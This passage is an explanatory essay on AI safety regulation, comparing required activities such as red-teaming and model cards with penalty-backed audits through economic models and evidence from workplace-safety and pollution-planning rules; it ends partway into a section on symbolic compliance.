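# Required safety activities versus audits with penalties: which gets real effort from AI developers?

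## What is the difference between requiring a safety activity and auditing for effort?

Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) try to limit the harm that AI systems cause, but developers, the companies that train the systems, do most of the practical work. Developers test their models before release, document the risks, monitor how customers use the product and guard the trained model against theft. The best-known form of testing is red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its failures before others do. All this safety work costs money and can delay a release, while much of the benefit goes to the public, so a government may want developers to do more of it than they would on their own.

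A regulator has two main instruments, mandates and audits with penalties. Under a mandate, the law requires the developer to carry out a task, such as a red-team exercise or a safety report, and officials judge compliance by whether the developer did it. In an audit with a penalty, an auditor checks the quality or results of the developer's safety work, and the developer faces a fine or another sanction if they fall short.

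A developer can satisfy a required safety activity by doing the work, but to avoid a penalty in an audit, it must also do the work well. The two are easy to confuse because both usually end with an official reading the developer's documents.

### Activity, effort and outcome

A rule about red-teaming can apply to the activity, the effort or the outcome. Activity means only that an exercise took place. Effort means how skilled the attackers were, how long they worked, how freely they could choose what to try, and whether the developer acted on what they found. Outcome means how often the system causes harm once people use it.

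Activities are the easiest to check because they leave records such as contracts, dates and reports. The public cares about outcomes, but officials mostly can't measure the outcomes of AI reliably and in time. If they could, they would have little reason to ask how a developer had spent its money. Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that a standard for results works only where the regulator can name the problem in advance and test for it. They imagine a restaurant that uses a general-purpose AI model to pass orders to the kitchen, which seems harmless, but the same model then starts answering customers' questions about life-threatening allergens. When disasters are rare, officials also can't tell from three years without one whether a developer was careful or lucky.

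Requiring a safety activity differs from auditing for effort because a developer can complete the activity without real effort. Real effort is work that lowers risk, as distinct from work that only produces evidence of compliance. The two kinds of work can cost the same, since a developer can spend heavily on a polished report. Perfunctory compliance means doing a required activity in a way that meets the rule but does little to lower risk.

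Some laws explicitly require effort. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), a study of American rules on food, chemicals and pollution, describes two contrasting rules. Massachusetts regulations on toxic chemicals require firms to demonstrate "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less of them. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists the situations that a plant's operating instructions must cover, from normal startup to emergency shutdown, and requires refresher training at least every three years. An inspector can check a plant's files against the federal list. To apply the Massachusetts wording, someone has to decide what a reasonable effort would have been, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors may struggle to enforce such loose criteria without being arbitrary. But tighter criteria take away a firm's freedom to fit its precautions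 to its own plant.

The Massachusetts law also requires firms to write a plan for reducing toxic chemicals, but not to carry it out. A red-teaming law with the same gap would let a developer find a serious flaw, record it accurately and release the model anyway.

### Three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer classify regulation by which stage of a firm's work it targets. A technology-based rule applies when the firm acts, and specifies the equipment it must use or the steps it must follow. A performance-based rule applies to the results. For example, it might cap workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and let the employer find the cheapest way to stay under the cap. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage. The firm must study its own hazards and write procedures for controlling them, and usually it must also follow those procedures and keep records.

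Their leading example of a management-based rule is the American system for meat and poultry, Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A processor identifies where contamination could enter or grow at each stage of production, chooses the points where it can control the contamination, and sets a limit for each point. It also writes down how it will monitor each limit and what it will do after a breach. Government guides offer examples, but the processor picks the limits and methods.

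In their analysis, which kind of rule suits an industry depends on how cheaply the government can measure results, how similar the firms are, and how stable their technology is. Performance rules suit industries where results are cheap to measure. Technology rules suit similar firms with stable technology, because one set of instructions will work for all of them. Management-based rules suit industries where the government can neither measure results well nor write instructions that fit every firm, and where firms know far more than officials about how their own conduct leads to harm.

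*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI belongs in that last group. Models differ in design, training and, above all, use, and they change quickly. The paper lists red-teaming, documentation, internal risk analysis, staff training and monitoring among the management measures a regulator might require of developers.

Rules that require red-teaming and documentation are usually management-based, though this depends on the wording. A management-based rule requires a developer to identify its own risks, choose suitable tests and write up the results. A statute that fixed the hours, attack methods and dangerous subjects to be covered would be closer to a technology-based rule, since it would dictate steps. A statute that banned the release of any model whose safeguards failed in more than one attack in a thousand would be a performance rule, with red-teaming used to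 measure the failure rate. The management-based version leaves the developer the most discretion, including over how hard to look for risks.

### What makes an audit an audit of effort

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) defines an audit, in the broadest sense, as an independent examination of an entity, made to express an opinion on it. The paper separates technology-oriented audits, which study what an AI system does when given different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which study how a company governs itself and controls quality. Either kind could reveal poor red-teaming. A technology-oriented auditor might attack the model afresh and find flaws the developer's team had missed, while a process-oriented auditor might read the team's logs and interview its members.

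An audit can also involve as little effort as the work it examines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information verify the safety claims of "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Because the general definition of an audit doesn't specify how much effort goes into it, the paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. An auditor who only confirms that a red-team report exists is helping to enforce a required activity, even if the contract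 calls this an audit.

Neither work defines an audit as something that has to end in a fine. The instrument at issue here needs both an examination of the quality of the work or its results and a penalty for a bad finding. Often it will be a random audit, meaning that the target or the date is chosen by chance so that the developer cannot prepare for it. The expected penalty is the probability of an audit multiplied by the detection rate (the probability that auditors recognise poor work when they audit it) and the size of the fine. How large it has to be depends on what the developer saves by doing poor work. Auditors can also make a false finding, which condemns work that the developer did in earnest.

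Laws often combine the two instruments. In the meat and poultry system that Coglianese and Lazer describe, processors must plan and keep records, government inspectors may review both, and the agriculture department also tests samples against limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. For AI, Coglianese and Crum want some form of auditing on top of required management practices, because they expect that firms left alone may "go through the motions". *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring official approval for developers of the most capable models, treats random or routine inspections as one way to catch a firm that neglects the safety measures in its authorisation, but acknowledges that it may be hard to verify that each measure works as intended. A government that combines the two still has to decide how much money and staff to spend on each, so it needs to know what each does alone.

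### A running example: the 10-million-dollar exercise and the 1-million-dollar one

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a law requires every developer to red-team a new model before release and file a report. A serious exercise costs $10 million, which pays for experienced attackers who work for months, choose their own lines of attack and have access to versions of the model that the public never sees. It also pays for engineers to fix the problems the attackers find. A thin exercise costs $1 million, which pays for a small team to spend two weeks running through a list of familiar attacks and writing down the results.

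Each exercise yields a report, and each report satisfies the rule. Thin work therefore saves the developer 9 million dollars.

The regulator reading one of these reports does not know which exercise produced it. Economists call this kind of choice, which one party makes and the other cannot observe, a hidden action, and they call the resulting problem moral hazard. Coglianese and Lazer describe the relation between government and firm similarly, as a principal-agent problem in which the government (the principal) wants something done and the firm that has to do it (the agent) has different interests and better information.

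Some actions are easier to hide from an inspector than others. Coglianese and Lazer observe that an occasional visit may be enough to establish whether a food plant has installed refrigeration equipment, but checking that work surfaces are kept clean may need an almost continuous presence, because the plant may clean them only while the inspector is there. Red-teaming involves both kinds of action. An invoice proves that the developer hired an outside team, but it is harder for an auditor who wasn't there to tell whether the team spent three weeks chasing an odd result or noted it and moved on. Logs may let the auditor reconstruct part of what happened, if the developer kept them and the auditor knows what to look for.

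The other problem for the regulator is that developers differ in how much they gain from careful work. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so the model's provider can charge them more for a safer one. Some managers also care about the harm itself. If earnest red-teaming is worth over 9 million dollars more to a developer than the thin kind, in avoided failures, loyal customers and peace of mind, the developer will run the earnest exercise whether or not anybody checks. A developer that gains less than 9 million from these benefits will run the thin one if nothing else is at stake.

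A developer's hidden type is a lasting trait that the regulator cannot observe, such as its concern for safety or its costs. Customers often can't observe it either. Brundage and colleagues warn of what economists call adverse selection, where responsible developers bear the higher cost of real safety work, less cautious ones can make similar claims for less, and buyers who can't tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful developers extra.

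A regulator can influence a developer's hidden action but can't change its hidden type. A large enough threat or reward would make it worthwhile for the second developer to do the exercise in earnest, and the developer's type determines how large the threat has to be. The first developer needs no threat, but the regulator doesn't know which of the two filed the report and will probably have to write one law for both.

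Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, judge a proposed AI rule by whether developers can comply with it at all and whether their compliance is reasonably likely to reduce the harm in question at a feasible cost. The red-teaming law in the example easily passes the first test, because any developer with 1 million dollars can comply. But because complying is so easy, compliance is little evidence that the harm has been reduced. An audit with a penalty is meant to get developers to do the missing 9 million dollars' worth of work, but it succeeds only if audits are likely enough, auditors can tell the thin exercise from the earnest one, and the fine is large enough to matter. The choice between the instruments depends on which of them gets more developers to run the earnest exercise, and under what conditions.

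## Why can a required activity be carried out with little effort?

A law that requires red-teaming can leave the developer to decide who attacks the model, how long they spend, what access they get, which harms they look for, and what to do about the flaws they find.

The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order required federal agencies to develop detailed guidelines, but the definition alone would cover both the 10-million-dollar exercise and the 1-million-dollar one.

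*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions that such a definition doesn't answer. Before an exercise starts, the organisers have to choose a version of the model, decide which safeguards are switched on, name the threat and define success. They also have to pick the attackers and give them time, computing power, instructions and some level of access. Afterwards, someone has to write up the findings, decide who may read them, fix the flaws and check that the fixes work.

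The paper compares six red-teaming exercises from before 2024, on systems including OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Anthropic's Claude. In two cases, red-teaming lasted six or seven months before release. Attackers who were crowdworkers or visitors to a live event spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. Some experts got versions of the model without its safeguards, while these participants could only send it messages through an interface. People with little time kept returning to the easiest kinds of harm to produce, so harder attacks could go untested. All six exercises counted as red-teaming, and none of the developers published the full cost.

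Critics have also complained that in-house red teams favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users would name. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) cites this complaint and proposes red-teaming by the public.

All six red-teaming exercises turned up problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Fixing a flaw may be a better response than cancelling a release, so this alone doesn't prove a lack of effort. But the developers often gave so little detail about their fixes that Feffer and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the fixes had dealt with the risks. An in-house team may never recommend blocking a release because of its conflicting interests, and an outside team that does recommend it usually can't enforce it. Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", though they relied on public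 reports and companies may do more in private. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming hasn't yet matched cybersecurity's tradition of attackers and their hosts holding each other responsible for reporting flaws.

### Would a more detailed rule help?

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published exercises and automated methods. The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including time limits, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. The researchers then tested the effect of the instructions alone. A language model rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions that named different harms at different levels of detail, then used each version to generate attacks on five target models. The success rate changed with the wording, even though the attacker and its method stayed the same.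 The choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model.

The attackers were programs, so the effect may be larger or smaller with human attackers. Still, the paper concludes that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions omitted. A developer that wants a reassuring report can get one without lying, by choosing which harms the instructions cover.

The experiment gives some reason for caution about having a regulator write the instructions itself. Instructions that named a broad kind of harm led to successful attacks 18.3 percent of the time. The rate was 16.1 percent for those that narrowed it to a subtype, and 17.3 percent for those that also named a specific harm. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm explicitly, although other differences between the templates may explain part of that gap. These differences are small, but they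 don't suggest that more detailed instructions alone make the exercise more thorough.

A rule also can't require developers to keep testing until they have found every flaw. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, compare red-teaming to software testing, where even a simple program can have too many possible paths to test them all. Developers often retrain a model on the flaws that red-teamers found and then attack it again, but Spelda and Stritecky argue that even several rounds can't provide dependable guarantees. The developer therefore decides when to stop, unless the law does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a team that finds no risks hasn't shown that the risks are low, particularly if it had limited access or resources.

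Some developers probably run thin exercises because they don't know what good ones look like, not because they want to save money. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), practitioners at Microsoft acknowledge many open questions about how to run these exercises and a "healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current ones work. Feffer and colleagues read the comments on red-teaming that the American standards agency had requested, and found that even companies with experience of it wanted more concrete guidance. Clearer guidance would help developers who don't know how to do the work, but it wouldn't give a reluctant developer any reason to spend the missing 9 million dollars.

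### Documentation

Documentation rules leave similar gaps. A common format is the model card, which describes what a model is for, how its makers trained and tested it, and where it fails. Many developers publish these cards voluntarily, so existing cards are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a law. They still show which sections people tend to skip.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examines 100 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Over 90 percent covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. They covered safety much less well, and over 80 percent had nothing on interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why the model gives its answers. Some developers also publish system cards, which are supposed to cover a whole product. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticises published examples for leaving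 out safety incidents that the developer has since fixed, and says most system cards omit the security controls around the model.

A law that required developers to fill in every heading wouldn't make the entries accurate. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and how their models performed in independent use.

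Writing a model card now also takes very little effort. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, built a system that drafts a card from the files and papers that developers produce anyway. They tried it on 48 models, and 26 of the cards contained no factual errors. Most of the errors in the others were minor. The drafts resembled the human-written originals less closely in sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

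Toma and colleagues hope to get more models documented, and their system could free a conscientious developer's staff to do more testing. But it also makes a complete, well-organised card weaker evidence than before that anyone spent much time studying the model.

### When visible work competes with hidden work

Gaps in a rule let a developer comply with little effort. A mandate could also make the work that outsiders can't see worse than it would be with no rule, if the developer moves staff from that work to the work outsiders can see. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem for employers in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

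In the model, an agent chooses how much effort to put into a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. The employer pays for each unit of measured performance, so the agent increases t₁ until the burden of a little more effort equals the reward for it. The employer pays nothing for t₂, so the agent increases it only until more effort becomes a burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the agent still puts some effort into t₂, because people are willing to do some work without a bonus.

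The effect of the reward on t₂ depends on how the tasks interact in the agent's costs. Let C₁₂ be the amount by which a little more t₁ raises the cost of a little more t₂, and let C₂₂ be how quickly the cost of extra t₂ rises as the agent does more of it. Each additional unit of t₁ then changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂. If the employer values an additional unit of each task at B₁ and B₂, the total value of getting one more unit of measured work is

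B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

The best reward equals this value, scaled down if the measurements are noisy and the agent dislikes risk. When the tasks compete for the same resources, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should offer a smaller reward than if the measured task were the only one. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the best reward may be zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate the extreme case with a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can see whether the job finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and the contractor divides the same hours between speed and detail. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor spends none on detail. If the job is worthless without that care, the owner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus.

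A developer's visible and hidden safety work compete if the same few experienced people attack the model and write the report, or if a fixed release date limits the time for both. They compete less if the developer can easily hire more people. A mandate differs from a bonus in that it doesn't reward a second report, so a developer diverts people only until it has satisfied the rule. This limits the damage from a light reporting duty but not from a very heavy one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can do better by giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers. For example, compliance staff could write the report while the red team keeps attacking the model, although the red team would still have to explain what it had found.

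The argument reverses if doing the visible task makes the hidden one cheaper. C₁₂ is then negative, and rewarding the measured work increases the unmeasured work too. In the running example, suppose the law requires a log from which someone else could repeat every attack. A serious team would want this log anyway. It helps engineers reproduce and fix flaws, which cuts the extra cost of an earnest exercise from 9 million dollars to 7 million. A developer that gains 8 million from earnest work will now do it without an audit. Suppose instead that the law requires a long report that a serious team wouldn't otherwise want. Writing it ties up the best attackers for weeks and raises the extra cost to 11 million. A developer that gains 10 million from earnest work would have done it before the law, but now it won't.

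### Why a developer stops at the visible minimum

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) explains low effort differently. In its model, the developer neglects hidden work because it expects to pay too little for the resulting harm, not because visible work competes with hidden work.

A vendor sells an AI system to a deployer, a company that builds the system into its own operations. The vendor chooses the system's auditability, t, which is how far outsiders can examine it, from 0 to 1. The vendor also chooses its mitigation, e, the work that reduces harm. The deployer buys the system only if t reaches a floor, t̄, which a procurement rule or certification scheme might set. The deployer then chooses how closely to monitor the system, m. The risk of harm is θ without mitigation and θ − e with it.

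If the deployer buys, the vendor's payoff is

B − kₜt²/2 − kₑe²/2 − λF(θ − e)[p(t, m) + Δ]

B is what the vendor earns from the sale. The next two terms are the costs of auditability and mitigation, and each additional unit costs more than the one before. The last term is the expected penalty, which is the product of the penalty's scale (λF), the risk of harm and the vendor's exposure to enforcement. That exposure consists of p, the probability that the vendor's openness and the deployer's monitoring produce usable evidence, and Δ, the additional exposure from independent audits. Burnat and Davidson set p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), where α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring contribute.

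The vendor loses the sale if auditability is below the floor. Raising auditability above the floor brings in no more revenue, costs money and makes it easier to gather evidence against the vendor. The deployer monitors a little less when auditability rises, but not by enough to cancel the increase in evidence. So if the sale is worth having, the vendor chooses exactly the floor, t = t̄.

For mitigation, the vendor compares the cost of a little more work with the resulting fall in its expected penalty. It chooses

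e* = (λF/kₑ)[H + Δ], where H = 1 − exp(−αt̄ − βm*)/(1 + βm*)

and m* is the monitoring that the deployer chooses in response. If the formula gives more than θ, the vendor stops at θ because no risk remains. H is somewhat larger than the probability of evidence, because a safer system also leads the deployer to monitor less, which benefits the vendor. Mitigation therefore rises with the penalty and with the vendor's exposure, and falls as the work gets more expensive.

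Burnat and Davidson define proxy compliance as an outcome where the vendor meets the visible floor exactly but mitigates less than would be best for society. The best level is the smaller of 1/kₑ and θ, which is 0.60 in their worked example, where the initial risk is 0.6, the floor is 0.2 and almost every other parameter is 1. They vary the independent audit exposure and the switching cost, which is how hard it is for the deployer to change vendors. A deployer that can't credibly threaten to leave or to demand compensation has less use for evidence, so it monitors less.

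| Setting | Switching cost | Audit exposure Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier to switch, no independent audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier to switch, independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Auditability is 0.2 in every row, so an official who looked only at the visible requirement would see three equally compliant vendors.

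The audit alone accounts for the result in the last row. Even if the deployer never monitors, the floor gives H a value of 0.18, so an audit exposure of about 0.42 would bring mitigation up to 0.60 however hard it was to switch. The example uses an exposure of 1, more than twice what is needed. The figure can't be read as an audit frequency, because Burnat and Davidson treat exposure as an index rather than a literal probability.

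The numbers are illustrative, and they depend heavily on the assumption that the vendor has no reason to mitigate except the penalty. The deployer can observe mitigation but buys based only on auditability, and the vendor neither cares about harm for its own sake nor has a reputation to protect over time. If customers paid more for safer systems, or if managers wanted to prevent harm, mitigation would be higher wherever it falls short of 0.60. The vendor also pays only in connection with harm, whereas an audit of effort could lead to a penalty for a cursory exercise before anyone got hurt. The independent audits in the example cost nothing and are never wrong. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that real audits can become ceremonies too, in which case they would add little to Δ.

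The model also supports documentation rules more than the term "proxy compliance" suggests. A higher floor produces more evidence, which gives the vendor a reason to mitigate more. In the example, the equations imply that raising the floor from 0.2 to about 0.92 would bring mitigation to 0.60 without any independent audit. But this works only because the evidence can lead to a penalty. If λF were zero, the vendor would meet the higher floor and do no mitigation. A requirement to keep attack logs that a regulator could use in an enforcement case is therefore more useful than one to publish a statement of safety principles.

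### The case for requiring the activity anyway

Even a red-teaming exercise done with little effort may find problems. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, including those with tasks of under an hour, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Attackers in a hurry tended to look for harms that were easy to produce, but these are also the harms ordinary users are most likely to run into.

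A mandate may also build capacity. The developer has to find someone to run the exercise, and that person may still be there for the next model. The exercise leaves a record, which makes it harder for managers to claim later that they didn't know about a flaw. Some expenses, such as building tools and arranging secure access, come mainly at the start. After that, another week of attacks costs less, which is the favourable case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

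The largest benefit may come from developers that would otherwise do nothing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten developers each have one serious flaw in their model. An earnest exercise has an 80 percent chance of finding the flaw, and a thin one has a 30 percent chance. Without a mandate, two developers run an earnest exercise, three run a thin one and five run none, so on average they find 2.5 of the ten flaws. If a mandate gets the last five to run a thin exercise, the average rises to 4. If all ten ran an earnest exercise, it would rise to 8.

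The mandate produces only 1.5 of the possible 5.5 additional discoveries, but it is cheap. The five new exercises cost 5 million dollars, or about 3 million for each additional flaw found. Moving everyone to earnest work would cost 77 million, or 14 million per flaw, before the cost of any audits. These figures depend heavily on how well the thin exercise works. If it had a 3 percent chance of finding the flaw instead of 30, the mandate would cost about 33 million dollars per flaw, and the money would be better spent on getting even one developer to do the work properly.

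The calculation also ignores how people react to the reports. If customers mistake a minimal exercise for a serious one, they may check less themselves or use the model for riskier work, and the mandate could then do more harm than good. Feffer and colleagues warn that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They recommend that reports state what resources the team used and which important risks it knowingly left untested. If a mandate required this information and the developer reported it truthfully, readers could tell the 1-million-dollar exercise from the 10-million-dollar one.

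## What did required safety programmes achieve in other fields?

Workplace and pollution regulators have required safety plans for decades. Officials also record injuries and pounds of chemicals released, so researchers can check whether the plans changed anything. Their estimates range from no visible effect to a drop in injuries of about a third. None of this evidence is about AI, and some of it applies poorly there.

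### California's rule for every employer

Since July 1991, California has required every employer to "establish, implement, and maintain an effective Injury and Illness Prevention Program". The employer has to put the programme in writing, name the people responsible, look for hazards and correct them, investigate injuries and train its staff. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is a management-based rule.

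Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, tested whether the rule had reduced injuries. Their study for the research organisation RAND covered manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care. State inspectors had made more than 55,000 visits in those industries over 17 years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Finds I2P2 Works in California, When It's Enforced* (2012).

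Inspectors had to check compliance with the rule on almost every visit, and they cited the employer for breaking it on about a quarter of visits. But leaders of the state agency, Cal/OSHA, told the researchers that inspectors usually looked no further than the written document if the employer had one. In about 20 percent of inspections, the only breach they cited was the lack of a proper written programme. They cited employers for failing to carry out specific duties, such as training workers or correcting hazards, in only about 5 percent.

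Injuries fell by an average of more than 20 percent in the two years after the second kind of citation, or about one injury fewer each year at a workplace with 100 employees (Insurance Journal, 2012). The researchers found no such improvement where inspectors had cited only the missing document. Mendeloff called the programme's effects "real, but not very large", and thought they were limited mainly because inspectors so often checked only the paperwork.

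In a draft from October 2011, Mendeloff and colleagues also compared employers' safety records from before the inspection. In two of their three data sets, employers cited for lacking a written programme had better records than employers who hadn't broken the rule at all. Employers cited for failing to train workers or investigate accidents had worse records. The employers without a written programme were mostly small, non-union workplaces on their first inspection, and some may have been running a decent programme without writing it down. A regulator that fines AI developers for missing documents could likewise fine some of the more careful ones.

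### How far to trust the 20 percent

Citations weren't random, because inspectors cited employers for the specific duties where they found something wrong, and those employers had worse records to begin with. Injury rates vary from year to year, so a workplace that has just had a bad year will tend to have a better one next, even without an inspection. To limit this problem, the researchers left out the year of the inspection, because accidents had prompted many of the visits, and compared employers with similar characteristics. They also found improvements after inspections that had nothing to do with an accident. This makes the result more credible, but part of the fall in injuries might have happened anyway.

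The result also depends on which injury records are used. The researchers found the effect in a federal survey that mainly covered workplaces with at least 40 employees, in manufacturing and a few other industries. They found no effect when they repeated the test with injury reports from the state's workers' compensation system. The survey is probably the better guide, because employers faced no penalty for failing to send those reports and many were missing. But the survey relied on employers' own counts, and an employer that has just had trouble with an inspector has a reason to count fewer injuries.

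The study found no improvement in California's statewide rate of workplace deaths relative to other states after 1991. The researchers gave this comparison little weight because many other factors affect the rate.

Even if the whole 20 percent is real, it measures what happened after an inspector found a failure in how an employer trained its workers or dealt with hazards, and cited the employer for it. That is close to an audit with a penalty, so the figure doesn't show what the mandate achieved by itself. The mandate still contributed, because it created the duties that inspectors could cite, and American federal law had no general requirement of this kind.

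### Why newly inspected employers didn't improve

During the first two years, inspectors found fewer breaches on first visits, as we would expect if the threat of inspection made employers prepare. After that, the number of employers without a written programme at their first inspection stopped falling. Employers who had already been inspected once did much better at their next inspection.

Mendeloff and colleagues suggest that the state's efforts to inform employers had failed, that inspections didn't deter them, or both. The agency's figures make weak deterrence plausible. Cal/OSHA inspected about 8,000 to 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year, so an average workplace could expect an inspection about once every 80 years. The chance of an inspection had fallen by almost half since the rule took effect. The median penalty for having no written programme was $140, which makes the expected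 penalty a little under two dollars a year. The agency aimed its planned inspections at dangerous industries, but even a workplace inspected every year would typically have paid only $140 each time.

The state could have raised the fine cheaply. Having inspectors check whether workplaces followed the document would have cost more, since an inspector who spends twice as long at each workplace can visit only half as many. Insurance Journal quoted one response to the study that called deeper inspection "a resource question that needs to be studied".

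Mendeloff and colleagues proposed that an inspector who finds a physical hazard, such as an unguarded machine, should ask the managers how their safety programme had allowed it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive works in much this way, using the risk assessment that British employers have to make. Mendeloff and colleagues didn't recommend inspecting the programme alone, because they thought employers might manage to create an image of compliance and inspectors would struggle to tell how good a particular trainer was. A hazard gives the inspector evidence about the programme's quality that a document can't supply. They also hoped that the improvements would last longer than the effect of an ordinary penalty, which usually fades within a year or two, but they had no data to test this.

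### A larger effect in construction

The California study may have missed some of the rule's benefit. It compared inspected employers with one another, so it couldn't detect an improvement at employers who had set up a proper programme simply because the law required one. Detecting that effect requires comparing places that have the rule with places that don't.

*The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (2014) tracks injury rates among plumbers, electricians, painters and roofers in 41 states from 1982 to 2008, and estimates how those rates differed when a state had a compulsory safety programme in force. Where few construction workers belonged to unions, compulsory programmes were associated with a 32 percent lower total injury rate and 38 percent fewer injuries that led to missed working days. The difference shrank as union membership rose. The paper's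 explanation is that joint union and management training already taught much of what the programmes required. About 75 percent of registered construction apprentices were in such training.

If that explanation is right, the mandate had the largest effect on employers who had been doing little, as in the example of the ten developers with one flaw each. It would also mean a rule can reduce harm without deep inspections. But the study didn't measure how strictly each state enforced its rule, or which employers followed it, so its results don't establish that the programmes worked without enforcement.

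The effect may be smaller than estimated. The federal safety agency expected injuries to fall by 15 to 35 percent at an employer that newly adopted a programme, and by about 12 percent if every employer in the country had one. An average of 32 percent across all employers in a low-union state, including those who ignored the rule, is surprisingly high by comparison. An earlier comparison of states by Smitha and colleagues, which the paper reviews, found reductions of 4 to 13 percent, depending on the statistical model.

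Injury rates are also hard to compare because employers report injuries more readily in some states than in others, and researchers can't observe this directly. The construction study used insurance premiums and the share of Hispanic workers as rough proxies, on the theory that Hispanic workers were less likely to challenge an employer who hid an injury. States may also pass safety laws after unusually bad years, when injuries would have fallen anyway, although 27 years of data reduce the risk of mistaking that fall for an effect of the law.

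The study didn't include deaths. Mendeloff and colleagues had warned that deaths and injuries in construction may move in opposite directions, because a safer site can turn a fatal fall into a broken leg, which adds an injury to the count. If so, a lower injury rate doesn't prove a lower risk of death. According to the construction study, this was unlikely to explain its results, since research had found that voluntary programmes made workplaces safer, and the programmes had reduced the more serious injuries most.

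*The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2008) evaluated a scheme in which employers chose to set up safety committees and have them certified. Injury rates at participating firms fell no faster than elsewhere, but among participants they fell further at firms that complied well than at firms that complied poorly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the committees probably did prevent injuries, but that too few firms ran them properly to affect the average. The firms that complied well may also have been better managed in other ways, so the committees may not explain the whole difference. Both groups were certified, so a regulator could not have told them apart by counting certificates.

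### Pollution plans that seem to have worked

The most favourable evidence for mandates comes from American states that required manufacturers to plan how to use or release less of their toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied whether these laws changed what plants did. The laws were also management-based, and Massachusetts didn't require plants to carry out their plans.

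Plants subject to such laws nevertheless cut their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process to use less of a chemical. The second finding makes the first more convincing, because it suggests how the releases might have fallen.

Another study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in the timing and features of states' pollution-prevention programmes. It found strong evidence that such programmes can affect releases, and that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 also had a significant effect. The two studies use related methods and the same kind of data, so they aren't independent proof, but together they make it less likely that the result is peculiar to one comparison.

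Both rely on what plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal register. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that when regulators get better at monitoring pollution, reported releases could go up or down, depending on whether the regulators can verify the reports. A plant under pressure to show progress might revise its estimates without changing its process. Bennear's finding on source reduction eases this concern a little, but it also relies on what plants reported.

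Planning alone may have been enough for two reasons. A plant that uses less of a chemical buys less of it and has less waste to dispose of, so managers who planned honestly could find savings they had overlooked. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this is the case where work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. Plants also had to publish their releases each year for neighbours and journalists to see. A manager who filed an empty plan would still have to report the same pounds of solvent the next year. Neither study separates these influences, so it is unclear how much the plans would have achieved without the public figures.

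### Symbolic compliance

A firm can respond to a law with visible signs of obedience, such as a written policy, a compliance officer or a public pledge. If these satisfy officials but the firm's work doesn't change, this is symbolic compliance. Unlike perfunctory compliance, it can happen even when nobody has done a task badly. For example, someone may sincerely write an excellent policy that the engineers never read.

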